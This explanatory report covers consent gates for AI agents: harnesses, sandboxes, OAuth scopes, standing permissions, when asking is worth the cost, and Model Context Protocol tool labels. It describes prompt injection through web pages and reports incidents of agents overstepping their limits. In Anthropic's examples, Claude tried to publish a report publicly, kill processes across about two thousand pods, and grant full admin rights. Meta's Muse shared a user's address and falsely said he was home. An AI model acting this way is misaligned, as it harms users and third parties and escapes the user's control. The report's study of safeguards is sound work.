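# User consent for AI agents' actions that reach outside systems

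## What is a consent gate?

A consent gate is a point at which an AI agent holds an action until the user approves or refuses it. AI agents are language models connected to software tools, and they now send messages, buy things, publish files and change records for their users. Many products let the agent do most of this work unattended and put a gate before particular actions. The user usually sees a short message with two buttons, or a question in the chat. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early agent that worked in a web browser, includes a typical case. A user told the agent to request a password reset by email. The agent drafted the email and then asked whether to send it.

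Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to move a business trip from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant reads the traveller's calendar to find the meeting behind the trip, then changes the entry. It searches the web using the traveller's name to find the programme of a conference where the traveller is speaking that week. It emails a client at another company to propose the new date, then buys a new ticket. A product could put a gate before all five actions, none, or, as most designers prefer, some.

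### The model, the harness and the tools

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. It cannot edit a file or remember yesterday's session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026), so other software, called the harness, has to supply those abilities. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define the harness as the layer between the model and its environment, excluding the environment itself. The code that opens the traveller's calendar is therefore part of the harness, but the calendar is not. Commercial names can obscure this distinction. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it, according to company documentation reported in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

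The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness gives the model the current state of the task and a list of tools. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given inputs, such as the mail tool with a recipient, a subject line and a body. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is done. The model only writes the request for an email, and ordinary code either sends the email or doesn't. A consent gate sits between the model's request and the code that carries it out.

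The gate guards against unwanted side effects. A side effect is any change or disclosure that remains after a tool call has finished. The new calendar entry, the email and the ticket are obvious cases. The web search also has a side effect, even though it changes none of the traveller's records, because the search company now has the traveller's name and the other search terms.

Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show confirmation prompts. The standard leaves the design of the interaction to each application.

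### Sandboxes and prompt injection

A sandbox is a technical limit on which folders, network addresses and other programs an agent's software can touch. It does a different job from permission rules, though people often group the two together as "security". UT Austin's slides for a course on agent permissions summarize the sandbox as "What can it touch?" and the approval rule as "When must it ask?" The two controls also run in different places. In Claude Code, according to the University of Vermont, the harness checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's file limits on a command whatever that command does.

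Gertler and colleagues argue that a sandbox and an approval rule can each fail while the other works. An agent can destroy files inside a sound sandbox if nobody required it to ask first, and an approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped its sandbox. In the business trip example, a sandbox might confine the assistant to one folder and a few websites. But if the assistant may use the mail tool, the sandbox will not stop it from sending an email that offers the client the wrong date.

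Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. The conference website might contain a hidden instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's calendar to a stranger's address. The page and the traveller's own request both reach the model as text, so the model can mistake one for the other. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI reports that the final model was susceptible in 23% of them, down from 62% without any safeguards, and that a manual review found only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. A gate on outgoing email gives the traveller a chance to notice the forwarded calendar and stop it from being sent.

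### The life of one gated action

The email to the client shows how a gate works in practice. The documentation for OpenAI's software kit for building agents describes the steps in enough detail to follow.

The model first proposes the email as a tool call. Before running the call, the harness checks whether the rule for that tool allows the action, forbids it or requires approval. A rule can also depend on the call's inputs. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, cancelling an order always needs approval, but sending an email needs it only if the subject line contains the word "spam". A more useful rule for the traveller would require approval for every recipient outside the traveller's own company. Some harnesses make such rules hard to switch off. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a call covered by a rule marked "ask" still needs confirmation in a mode that otherwise bypasses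 permission checks.

If the rule requires approval and nobody has decided yet, the harness does not run the tool. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption, pauses, and returns the pending request to the application with a saved state from which the work can resume. The application then shows the request to the user. OpenAI's sample wording names the agent, the tool and the inputs, and ends with a yes-or-no question. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for personal agents that works similarly. The user sees the proposed action and its inputs, and answers with a button in a chat channel or on a web page.

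If the traveller is in a meeting when the request arrives, the application can write the saved state to a database, shut down, and continue the same run hours later. The traveller can also answer requests separately. If the email and the ticket purchase are both waiting, approving the email sends it while the purchase stays on hold.

If the user approves, the harness resumes where it stopped and runs the call it was holding. If the user refuses, the harness sends the model a rejection message instead of a result, and the application can choose the wording. The model can still continue the task, and might redraft the email or work on the parts of the trip that don't depend on it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also lets users attach a comment to either answer, so the traveller could refuse and add that the client prefers Friday.

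The harness can store whatever happens next. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs its own coding agent, Codex, and lists user prompts, approval decisions and tool results among the events the agent's logs can capture. Together these make up a consent record, an account of what the agent asked, what the user saw, who decided, and what then ran.

In this sequence the harness stops the action, whereas Operator relied on the model to stop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the model to ask before it finalised tasks with "external side effects". The stop therefore depended on the model recognising when to ask, which it usually but not always did in OpenAI's tests. Gertler and colleagues insist that such guidance is no substitute for an enforced rule, and that mandatory checks need controls outside the model's discretion. That seems right where the harness can distinguish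 one action from another. This is harder when an agent operates a browser by mouse and keyboard, because the harness receives much the same input for the click that buys the ticket as for any other click. OpenAI's kit can hold mouse actions for approval, but a single request may cover a batch, such as moving the pointer and clicking, from which the traveller can learn little about what the click will do.

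### Three meanings of consent

The traveller already gave a kind of consent by connecting the assistant to a calendar and a mailbox. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT handle these connections through OAuth, a standard that lets one company's application use an account at another. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes the purpose as giving an application limited access to a service, which it can obtain with the account owner's approval. The traveller clicks "connect", the mail provider shows a page that describes the access, and the traveller agrees. The provider then issues the assistant a token, a credential that the assistant sends with its later requests. The grant has a scope, which might include reading the calendar and sending mail. It determines whether the assistant can send mail from this account at all, and the traveller gives it before the email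 to the client exists.

A standing permission is an approval that the user gives once and that covers later actions of the same kind. The familiar form is a button that reads "always allow" or "don't ask again". Its reach varies a good deal between products:

- In OpenAI's kit, an approval can hold for one tool until the end of the run.
- Codex users can approve a type of action for the current session.
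- Cloudscape Design System, a set of guidelines for interface designers, describes an "Allow for this chat" option, after which the tool runs automatically and the conversation displays a confirmation.
- The Claude chatbot has a setting for each permission, with the choices "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", as Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found when they tried five commercial agents.

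A traveller who had given standing permission to send email would not see the message to the client before the agent sent it. Anthropic limits this risk in Claude Code by offering broader permissions only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

Approval of a single action is narrower than either of these. The traveller approves one email, with specific text, to a specific client, and the next email needs separate approval. From here on, this report is mainly about this kind of consent, with account connections and standing permissions as background.

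One product may use all three. According to Microsoft, once a user connects an outside service to Microsoft 365 Copilot, operations that only retrieve data need no confirmation by default. For other operations, Copilot shows the user the data it is about to send and lets them allow or decline. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a similar scheme for custom connections in ChatGPT. A developer can flag an operation as "consequential"; OpenAI's example is booking and paying for a hotel room. ChatGPT then asks every time and hides the "always allow" button. If the developer sets no flag, ChatGPT treats plain retrieval as harmless and everything else as consequential. Under these defaults, the traveller would have to give new approval for the ticket even if they had connected the airline account months earlier.

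### From phone permissions to Operator

Smartphones made permission prompts an everyday experience. Applications on older desktop systems inherited all the powers of the person who ran them, whereas phone applications started with few and had to request more. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) reported that Android presented 124 permissions through warnings at installation, while Apple's iOS asked about only two, at the moment of use. People who see the same warning often enough stop reading it, so Felt and colleagues wanted to save interruptions for actions that were both harmful and hard to undo. By their criteria, only 16% of 83 phone permissions needed a dialog that interrupts the user. Android 6.0 moved requests for sensitive permissions to the moment of use (Lake, 2015, *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*), and Android 10 later let users choose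 between always, only while using the app, and never for some of them. Most of these prompts concerned access to something, such as contacts or location. Text messages on iOS came closer to a modern consent gate, because an application could compose a message, but the system showed the user an editable preview and sent nothing until the user pressed the button.

Operator applied the same idea to an agent that could use almost any website. OpenAI released it on January 23, 2025 as a research preview for paying users in the United States. It asked for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, handed the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details, and declined banking transactions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). OpenAI had first run the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused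 some nuisance, 8 of which took only minutes to reverse. The other 5 were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a reminder to take medication on the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small, but a user could have caught each of these mistakes by looking at the action before it ran. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode". When Michael and Roesner tried agent mode in 2026, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and it accessed a Gmail account freely, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for the same kind of access.

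## Why should some actions wait for the user's explicit yes?

An agent that asked before every click would save its user little work, so designers have to choose which actions are worth an interruption. The most common reasons for asking first are that the action's effects may be impossible to undo, that they may fall on people other than the user, that the action may commit the user's money, name or legal position, that the agent may have misread the task, and that it may be following text a stranger planted in a web page. Buying the wrong plane ticket can involve several of these at once, but they are worth considering separately because the user's approval addresses some much better than others.

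### Irreversible effects

A delivered email or a paid deposit is hard to take back, as *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out. If the traveller's assistant moves the calendar entry to the wrong day, the traveller can move it again. If it emails the client the wrong date, a second email can correct the mistake, but the client may already have rearranged a week around the first. Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that the harder an action is to repair, the more review it deserves before it runs. They would judge an "undo" by whether it reverses the action's consequences, since restoring a file on one computer does not retract a public release.

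An approval gate lets the user decide at the last moment when a refusal can still stop an action, such as sending an email. Approval doesn't make the email any easier to recall, so the gate has to come before the action takes effect. Shi and DiFranzo note that a stop after the payment or the delivery records consent too late.

Disclosure is harder to handle, because an agent often reads sensitive material long before it proposes anything that needs the user's approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can refuse to send the reply, but the agent has already read the records and may have passed them to the company that runs the model. It could also leak them by another route that needs no approval. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example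 from a workshop of 30 experts, in which an agent shares the user's address with a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant while the first still has the address.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts web searches and file reading among the reversible actions that generally need no approval. These actions leave the records unchanged, but any information they disclose cannot be taken back.

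Gates can limit an agent's "maximum completed effect", which OpenAI's guide defines as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Without gates, the traveller's assistant could buy a non-refundable ticket and send the client a wrong message. With gates on mail and purchases, the worst it could complete alone would be a wrong calendar entry, plus whatever the search company learned from the search. The decision doesn't have to be the user's, since a payment system that rejects amounts above a fixed limit also reduces the maximum completed effect.

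Requiring the user's explicit yes is most useful for sequences of actions. OpenAI warns that an agent with both access to sensitive data and permission to send messages outside could leak that data. A designer who considers one tool at a time could easily approve both.

### Effects on other people

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent an automatic message saying that Robb was there. The buyer, who had driven 30 minutes, waited and left angry, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Robb did not know at the time that Muse had done any of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). He later learned that Muse could share his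 address because he had granted it "always allow" permissions when he first connected it. He had assumed that it would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

Requiring Robb's approval would probably have helped both men, because he knew he was out and had no reason to approve a message that said otherwise. But that protection depended on Robb's knowledge and goodwill. If he had tapped "approve" without reading, the buyer would have made the same wasted trip without having consented to it.

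Most messages don't need the recipient's consent. The client doesn't have to agree to receive an email proposing Thursday, whether the traveller or the assistant wrote it. But the user's consent isn't enough when an action depends on a right the user doesn't have. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a shared calendar, where access doesn't imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. If the assistant asks whether to cancel a colleague's meeting and the traveller says yes, the assistant still has no authority to cancel it.

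The same gap exists when an agent reads data. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press that an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote. They may never have agreed to that. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source personal agent, calls this "asymmetric consent". If one employee connects a shared workspace, the agent can combine colleagues' comments and schedules without their knowledge. Asking that employee to approve each outgoing message would not inform the colleagues or get their consent.

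Sometimes the user has every reason to approve an action that harms someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helped one user in a small grid world shared with a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in between 27% and 96% of the generated environments, depending strongly on what it was optimising for and how capable it was. Grid worlds are too simple to show how often office assistants do this, but they show that an agent can harm a bystander while serving its user well. In that case, asking the user is unlikely to prevent the harm.

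Requiring approval also can't give users expertise they lack. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes an incident at Meta in which an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer to an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours some engineers had access to sensitive data that they weren't authorised to see. An approval step would have let the engineer read the post first, but the engineer might not have spotted the error.

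Third parties need some protection of their own, such as notice that an agent acted, a way to identify the action, and a route to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo looked for these in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30, but a way to contest an action was clearly visible in only one. The sample was hand-picked, and one researcher did most of the coding. The findings also cover only what developers and researchers write about, and companies may have complaint routes they don't document.

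### Money, name and legal position

Consent works better when the user is committing something of their own. A traveller is entitled to decide whether to spend $500 on a flight, so a yes to a clearly described purchase is enough for the agent to go ahead. Without that yes, the agent has to guess whether the original request covered the purchase.

OpenAI's guide gives an example of how that guess can go wrong. An agent that processes a company's invoices notices that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew so that the invoices can keep moving. The company may already allow payments to this vendor, and the amount may be under the limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends letting the agent handle routine invoices and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

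Approval has to come from someone with the authority to make the commitment. A clerk who clicks "approve" on a contract renewal may have no more authority to sign contracts than the agent does. The person also has to know what they are committing to. If the request mentions only a payment, they may not realize they are also renewing a contract.

### Misread tasks and planted instructions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two ways a well-meaning agent can go wrong. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user wouldn't approve, such as using a password it found. An agent can also be mistaken about what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy.

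Anthropic gives several examples adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

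Asking helps most here because the user knows what they meant, and a question such as "Delete these branches from the shared server?" takes seconds to answer. But the question has to match what the agent is about to do. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as travel planning. In one case, the agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4th, while the screenshot showed July 9th. A user relying on the list would have approved the wrong trip. In five of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error.

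Prompt injection is harder for the user to judge. The traveller would probably notice a calendar going to a stranger, but an attacker can pick a less suspicious address. If the hidden text names a conference "registration desk", the traveller may see only a plausible request to email the desk, not the instruction behind it. The attack then succeeds unless the traveller refuses. OpenAI's guide therefore recommends controls that prevent untrusted content from authorising a consequential action by itself, and tests that place harmful instructions inside otherwise useful material.

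### When is asking worth the cost?

A simple calculation can help decide whether to interrupt the user. Let p be the chance that the user wants the action, L the loss if the agent takes an action the user doesn't want, c the loss from asking, and d the chance that the user catches an unwanted action when asked.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the user pays c every time, and some unwanted actions still get through, so the expected cost is c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Asking is the cheaper choice when:

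d(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that it has found the right ticket. A wrong ticket would cost the traveller $500, and answering a question would take $1 worth of their time. If the traveller would catch any mistake when asked, asking avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × $500 = $10. Asking therefore saves $9 on average, even though the traveller will say yes 49 times out of 50.

With the other numbers held fixed, asking is no longer worthwhile if the assistant is more than 99.8% sure, if the possible loss is below $50, or if the traveller catches fewer than 10% of mistakes. A catch rate that low is plausible, since testers in one Anthropic experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

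The reasoning goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or prepare a calendar entry without asking. Horvitz assigned each choice one value if the user wanted the help and another if they didn't. The program weighted these values by their probabilities and took the choice with the highest total.

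This gives two probability thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The upper threshold is p = 1 − c/(dL), or 0.998 for the ticket, and the inequality above is a special case of it. The lower threshold also depends on how much the user would gain from the action. If the right ticket is worth $100 to the traveller and the traveller catches every mistake, asking is better than doing nothing once p is above 1%. The assistant should therefore ask across almost the whole range of probabilities.

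The stakes in LookOut were much lower. A wrong guess might put an unwanted calendar window in front of a busy user, who could close it. Horvitz was mostly concerned with distraction, and noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in other work. He also pointed out that designers can set the thresholds directly, without calculation, although they are then implicitly judging how bad a mistake would be. A rule such as "always ask before sending email" sets a threshold this way, based on the judgement that the possible loss is large enough that even a confident agent should stop.

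Among other things, the inequality leaves out wrong refusals, where the user turns down an action they would have wanted. If the traveller wrongly refuses 1% of good tickets and loses $100 each time, the cost of asking rises by about 98 cents, nearly doubling.

Treating c as a single number also makes it easy to overlook the cost of waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models agents that need information from a person, separates the costs of submitting a question, answering it, and waiting for the answer. If the traveller is in a three-hour meeting while the fare rises by $5 an hour, waiting adds $15 to the cost of asking, which then exceeds the $10 that asking saves.

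The assistant still needs permission to buy the ticket. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that authorization can't be treated as a cost that a large enough benefit outweighs. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask, but it may not act on an outside system. The inequality can help it choose among actions the user has already authorized, but can't authorize new ones. Third parties' losses appear in L only if a designer includes them, and even then the calculation doesn't amount to their consent.

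The agent's estimate of p is also least reliable in the cases where it matters most. An agent that has misread the task may be very confident in its reading, and injected text can make an attacker's request look like part of the job. For actions with a large L, a fixed rule based on the type of action seems safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

Finally, the inequality covers one decision, while agents often take dozens of steps that build on each other. Zhou and colleagues developed a model that schedules checks during a long task to minimise the user's total time, including the time spent finding a mistake and redoing the work after it. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. This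 is good evidence for checking long tasks partway through. But the model assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, and a sent email can't be redone. The agent therefore needs to ask before any irreversible action, even if the schedule doesn't place a check there.

### Would narrower access be better than asking?

A designer can often make a dangerous action impossible instead of asking the user about it. An agent with no connection to public websites can't publish a report on one, even if its user carelessly approves it. Anthropic moved in this direction with the sandboxing features it announced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company argues for fixed limits on files, networks and running programs, rather than relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

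Three incidents from inside Anthropic are a useful test of this idea. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an automated reviewer, rather than a person, stopped each of them:

- Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
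- A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role that would have granted full administrative control over the whole cloud account.

Anthropic chose these examples itself, so they show what kinds of action need stopping but not how common those actions are. Narrower access could have prevented all three. A network rule could have blocked the public site, and the agent didn't need the power to delete other people's jobs or grant administrator roles. The billing case is the most interesting because granting a role doesn't destroy or disclose anything by itself, but it would have allowed later actions to have larger effects.

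The objection is largely right, and designers should remove access that a task doesn't need before they think about prompts. But removing access isn't always practical. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The task itself may also require the risky ability. InfoQ reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures along outgoing paths that it had deliberately permitted. The traveller's assistant has to be able to email the client, and restricting its recipients wouldn't stop it from sending the wrong date, which the traveller could catch.

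OpenAI's guide recommends giving the agent access only to what the current task requires, for as long as the task lasts, and still requiring separate approval for consequential actions within that access. Narrow access also limits problems that a later approval can't prevent, such as the agent reading sensitive data before anyone sees a request, or the user sharing colleagues' messages without the right to do so. For the business trip, the assistant could have access to the relevant calendar entry and the client's recent emails rather than the whole mailbox, and still have to ask before it writes to the client or buys the ticket.

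## How are actions that change something told apart from actions that reach outside?

Permission menus often rank an agent's actions on a single scale, with reading at the safe end and sending or deleting at the dangerous end. This mixes up two questions. The first is whether an action creates, changes or deletes data, wherever that data lies. If it does, it's a modifying action. The second is whether its effect, or any data it uses, reaches people or systems outside the user's own workspace. If so, it's an external action. An action can be one, both or neither, and the business trip includes every combination:

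| | Stays in the user's workspace | Reaches outside |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading the traveller's calendar | Searching the web for the traveller's name |
| Changes data | Moving a private calendar entry | Emailing the client, buying the ticket |

The workspace here means the files and accounts the user controls, including accounts on another company's computers. The traveller's calendar is probably stored on a Google or Microsoft server, but moving a private entry doesn't reveal the trip to anyone new. The email and the purchase both reach outside and change data, because the email leaves a new message in the client's mailbox and the purchase creates a booking and a charge.

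The right cell depends on exactly what the agent does. If the calendar entry has guests, many calendar services send them the new time, so the same edit becomes external. If the assistant emails the itinerary to the traveller's own address, it creates a message but reaches nobody else.

### Disclosure without change

A rule that only covers changes would miss the web search, whose only side effect is disclosing the query to the search company. How much this matters depends on the query. A speaker's name is probably on the public programme already, so searching for it gives away very little. But if the assistant has seen a medical appointment in the calendar and uses the same tool to search for the traveller's name together with the name of a clinic, it discloses something private without changing anything.

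One developer's ChatGPT app had only read-only tools, but ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it used one. In *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff explained that such tools aren't automatically exempt because they can still leak data to servers, and described the confirmations as "pretty intentionally cautious".

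The principles in the Model Context Protocol (2025) also treat disclosure separately, requiring an application to get the user's consent before it exposes their data to a server and again before it runs a tool. The protocol's current page on tools recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent data leaks. For a web search, the inputs are the right thing to show, because the search company receives the query.

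### Reversibility as a third question

A rule that only covers outside effects misses harmful changes inside the workspace. For example, the assistant might tidy up after the trip and permanently delete a folder with the only copies of the traveller's receipts. Nobody outside the workspace learns anything, but the traveller can no longer claim the expenses.

Moving the calendar entry belongs in the same cell of the table as this deletion, but the traveller can move it back in seconds. The two original questions don't separate these cases, so a designer also needs to ask whether the user can undo the action. The answer varies within the other cells too. Buying a refundable ticket and buying a non-refundable one both change data and reach outside, but the traveller can't get the money back for the second. The traveller can't undo the web search either.

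Whether an action can be undone also depends on timing and on other people. A refundable fare can't be refunded after the deadline, and deleting a public post doesn't fully undo it if people have already read it.

OpenAI uses similar criteria for apps connected to ChatGPT. According to its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an action may call for extra review if the user can't easily reverse it, if it reveals sensitive data, or if it has effects in another service. Invitations, edits to records and the sharing of health information are among the examples. A private edit and a disclosure can therefore both need extra review, for different reasons.

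### The Model Context Protocol's four labels

A harness can apply these distinctions only if it knows what each tool does. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's application connects to it. The server sends the client a list of tools with their names, descriptions and expected inputs. Since March 2025, it has also been able to attach labels, called "annotations", that describe each tool's behaviour.

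Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference for the official Python library, defines them as follows:

| Label | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates, rather than only adding things | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | false |
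| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | true |

The current revision of the protocol, released on July 28, 2026, changed much of how clients and servers communicate, but its changelog lists no changes to these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The readOnlyHint label roughly indicates whether an action modifies anything. The openWorldHint label indicates whether it reaches outside. In the protocol's example, a web search tool has an open world, while a tool for the agent's own memory doesn't.

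The other two labels matter only for tools that aren't read-only. Setting the calendar entry to Thursday is idempotent, because doing it twice still leaves the meeting on Thursday. Buying a ticket isn't, because a second call could buy a second ticket. A client can use the idempotent label to judge whether it can safely repeat a call after a network failure, but not how much harm the first call can do. For example, permanently deleting the receipts is idempotent, because a second deletion finds nothing left to delete.

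None of the four labels directly covers reversibility. The nearest is destructiveHint, but the protocol defines destructive updates in contrast to additive ones. An email only adds a message to a mailbox, so a developer could reasonably label a mail tool non-destructive even though nobody can recall a delivered email. Moving a file to the recycle bin might count as destructive, although the user can easily restore it.

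When a label is missing, the client should assume the worst, which is that the tool might change things, destroy data, cause further effects if called again, and reach outside systems. Programmers have to build these defaults into the client themselves. In the Python library, a missing label has the value None, which Python treats as false in a simple test. If a programmer writes "ask when openWorldHint is true" and forgets to fill in the default, the client will treat an unlabelled tool as unable to reach outside systems, which is the reverse of the protocol's default.

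In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote that many servers had no labels, and that clients varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults.

### How ChatGPT, VS Code and Claude Code use the labels

ChatGPT's developer mode lets people connect and test their own tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT treats any tool without readOnlyHint as a write tool, and it asks for confirmation before write actions by default. In *Quick Fix*, developer Nick Taylor describes finding that tools that only fetched articles appeared as write tools, and fixing this by adding readOnlyHint and openWorldHint to each one. The missing labels had made ChatGPT more cautious than it needed to be, because the defaults are designed to err on the side of caution.

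Other ChatGPT users have had a wider choice since June 2026. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026) describes three settings, under which connected apps ask always, before making changes, or only before important changes. The middle setting, labelled "Allow read actions" in the menu, requires approval only for actions that change something. A lookup that sends the traveller's name to an outside service would therefore run without asking, unless another of ChatGPT's safeguards intervened. The "Allow low-risk actions" setting could in principle handle such a lookup better, because OpenAI's account of risk includes disclosure.

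Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing software, also lets agents use tools from these servers. In *MCP Tool Annotations*, a post that promotes a competing way of controlling tools, Dumbris (2026) reported in March that Visual Studio Code ran read-only tools without asking and showed a confirmation for all others. The program's more recent documentation, *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, says that approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and any earlier approvals. It tells developers not to assume that readOnlyHint will bypass approval, or that every call will prompt the user.

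With Claude Code, users make the main decision earlier, when they connect a server. Anthropic's documentation tells them to verify that they trust each server before connecting it, and warns that servers that fetch outside content can expose them to prompt injection. Dumbris reports that Claude Code uses the readOnlyHint label to decide which tools can run at the same time. This makes sense because read-only calls can't overwrite each other's changes, but it has nothing to do with consent. Two searches that run at the same time can each disclose something.

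Dumbris also describes GitHub's server, which has a mode that offers only read-only tools. About 17% of users turn it on. Dumbris found that all four of these products use the readOnlyHint label, but found none using openWorldHint. The protocol's maintainers suggest using openWorldHint to examine a tool's output for untrusted content and to flag that the agent has crossed a trust boundary. The protocol thus distinguishes modifying actions from external ones, but this distinction has had less influence on what users see.

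### What OpenAI requires of tools that publish or send

OpenAI is stricter about labels when developers want to list a plugin in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. A plugin is a package that can connect these products to an outside service. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to explicitly set readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint to true or false on every tool, even though the protocol has defaults for labels left unset.

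OpenAI requires a tool that posts messages, sends emails or uploads files to set readOnlyHint to false. The tool must also set destructiveHint to true if the action is irreversible, which makes OpenAI's version of this label wider than the protocol's. Being able to undo an action isn't enough by itself to justify setting destructiveHint to false. The tool must set openWorldHint to true if it can reach the public or an arbitrary destination. A tool that works only within a private account, workspace or catalogue may set it to false, even if another company hosts the service.

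Applied to the business trip, these rules might give the following labels:

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | true | false | false |
| Move a private calendar entry | false | true | false |
| Search the web | true | false | true |
| Email any address | false | true | true |
| Buy a ticket from one airline | false | true | possibly false |

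The last row is hypothetical because OpenAI currently allows plugins to sell only physical goods, but it shows that a client that looked only at these labels couldn't tell a trivial edit from a $500 purchase. Moving the calendar entry counts as destructive because it overwrites the old date, and the airline's tool might count as closed because it works with a single company's catalogue.

OpenAI's guidelines state that labels don't grant permission and don't replace human confirmation for irreversible operations. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells developers to require confirmation for consequential write actions, while the labels help ChatGPT and Codex choose suitable safeguards.

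### Nobody has to verify the labels

The person who writes a tool usually also writes its labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When the labels were first discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. In the adopted protocol, every label is a hint that clients are supposed to treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

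By default, a client should treat an unlabelled tool as dangerous, so a label that warns of danger adds no information. Only a reassuring label, such as "read-only" or "not open-world", can change what the client does, and these are also the labels that a malicious author has a reason to fake. The labels are therefore useful mainly where the client has some other reason to trust the server, for instance because the user's employer runs it. According to the protocol's maintainers, most clients in practice accept installation as sufficient reason to trust a server.

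Developers can also mislabel tools by honest mistake. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer whose plugin OpenAI had rejected suspected that the labels on one tool were the reason. The tool created a session on the developer's own server. OpenAI's current guidelines require readOnlyHint to be false for any tool that starts a job or workflow with a stored state, which covers this one. It's easy to mistake such a tool for a lookup because it doesn't change the user's data.

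In an earlier version of its guidelines, OpenAI called incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection". This suggests errors aren't rare among tools that developers submit for review. But OpenAI gives no figure, and developers can run servers that never go through such a review, so it's unclear how accurate labels are in everyday use.

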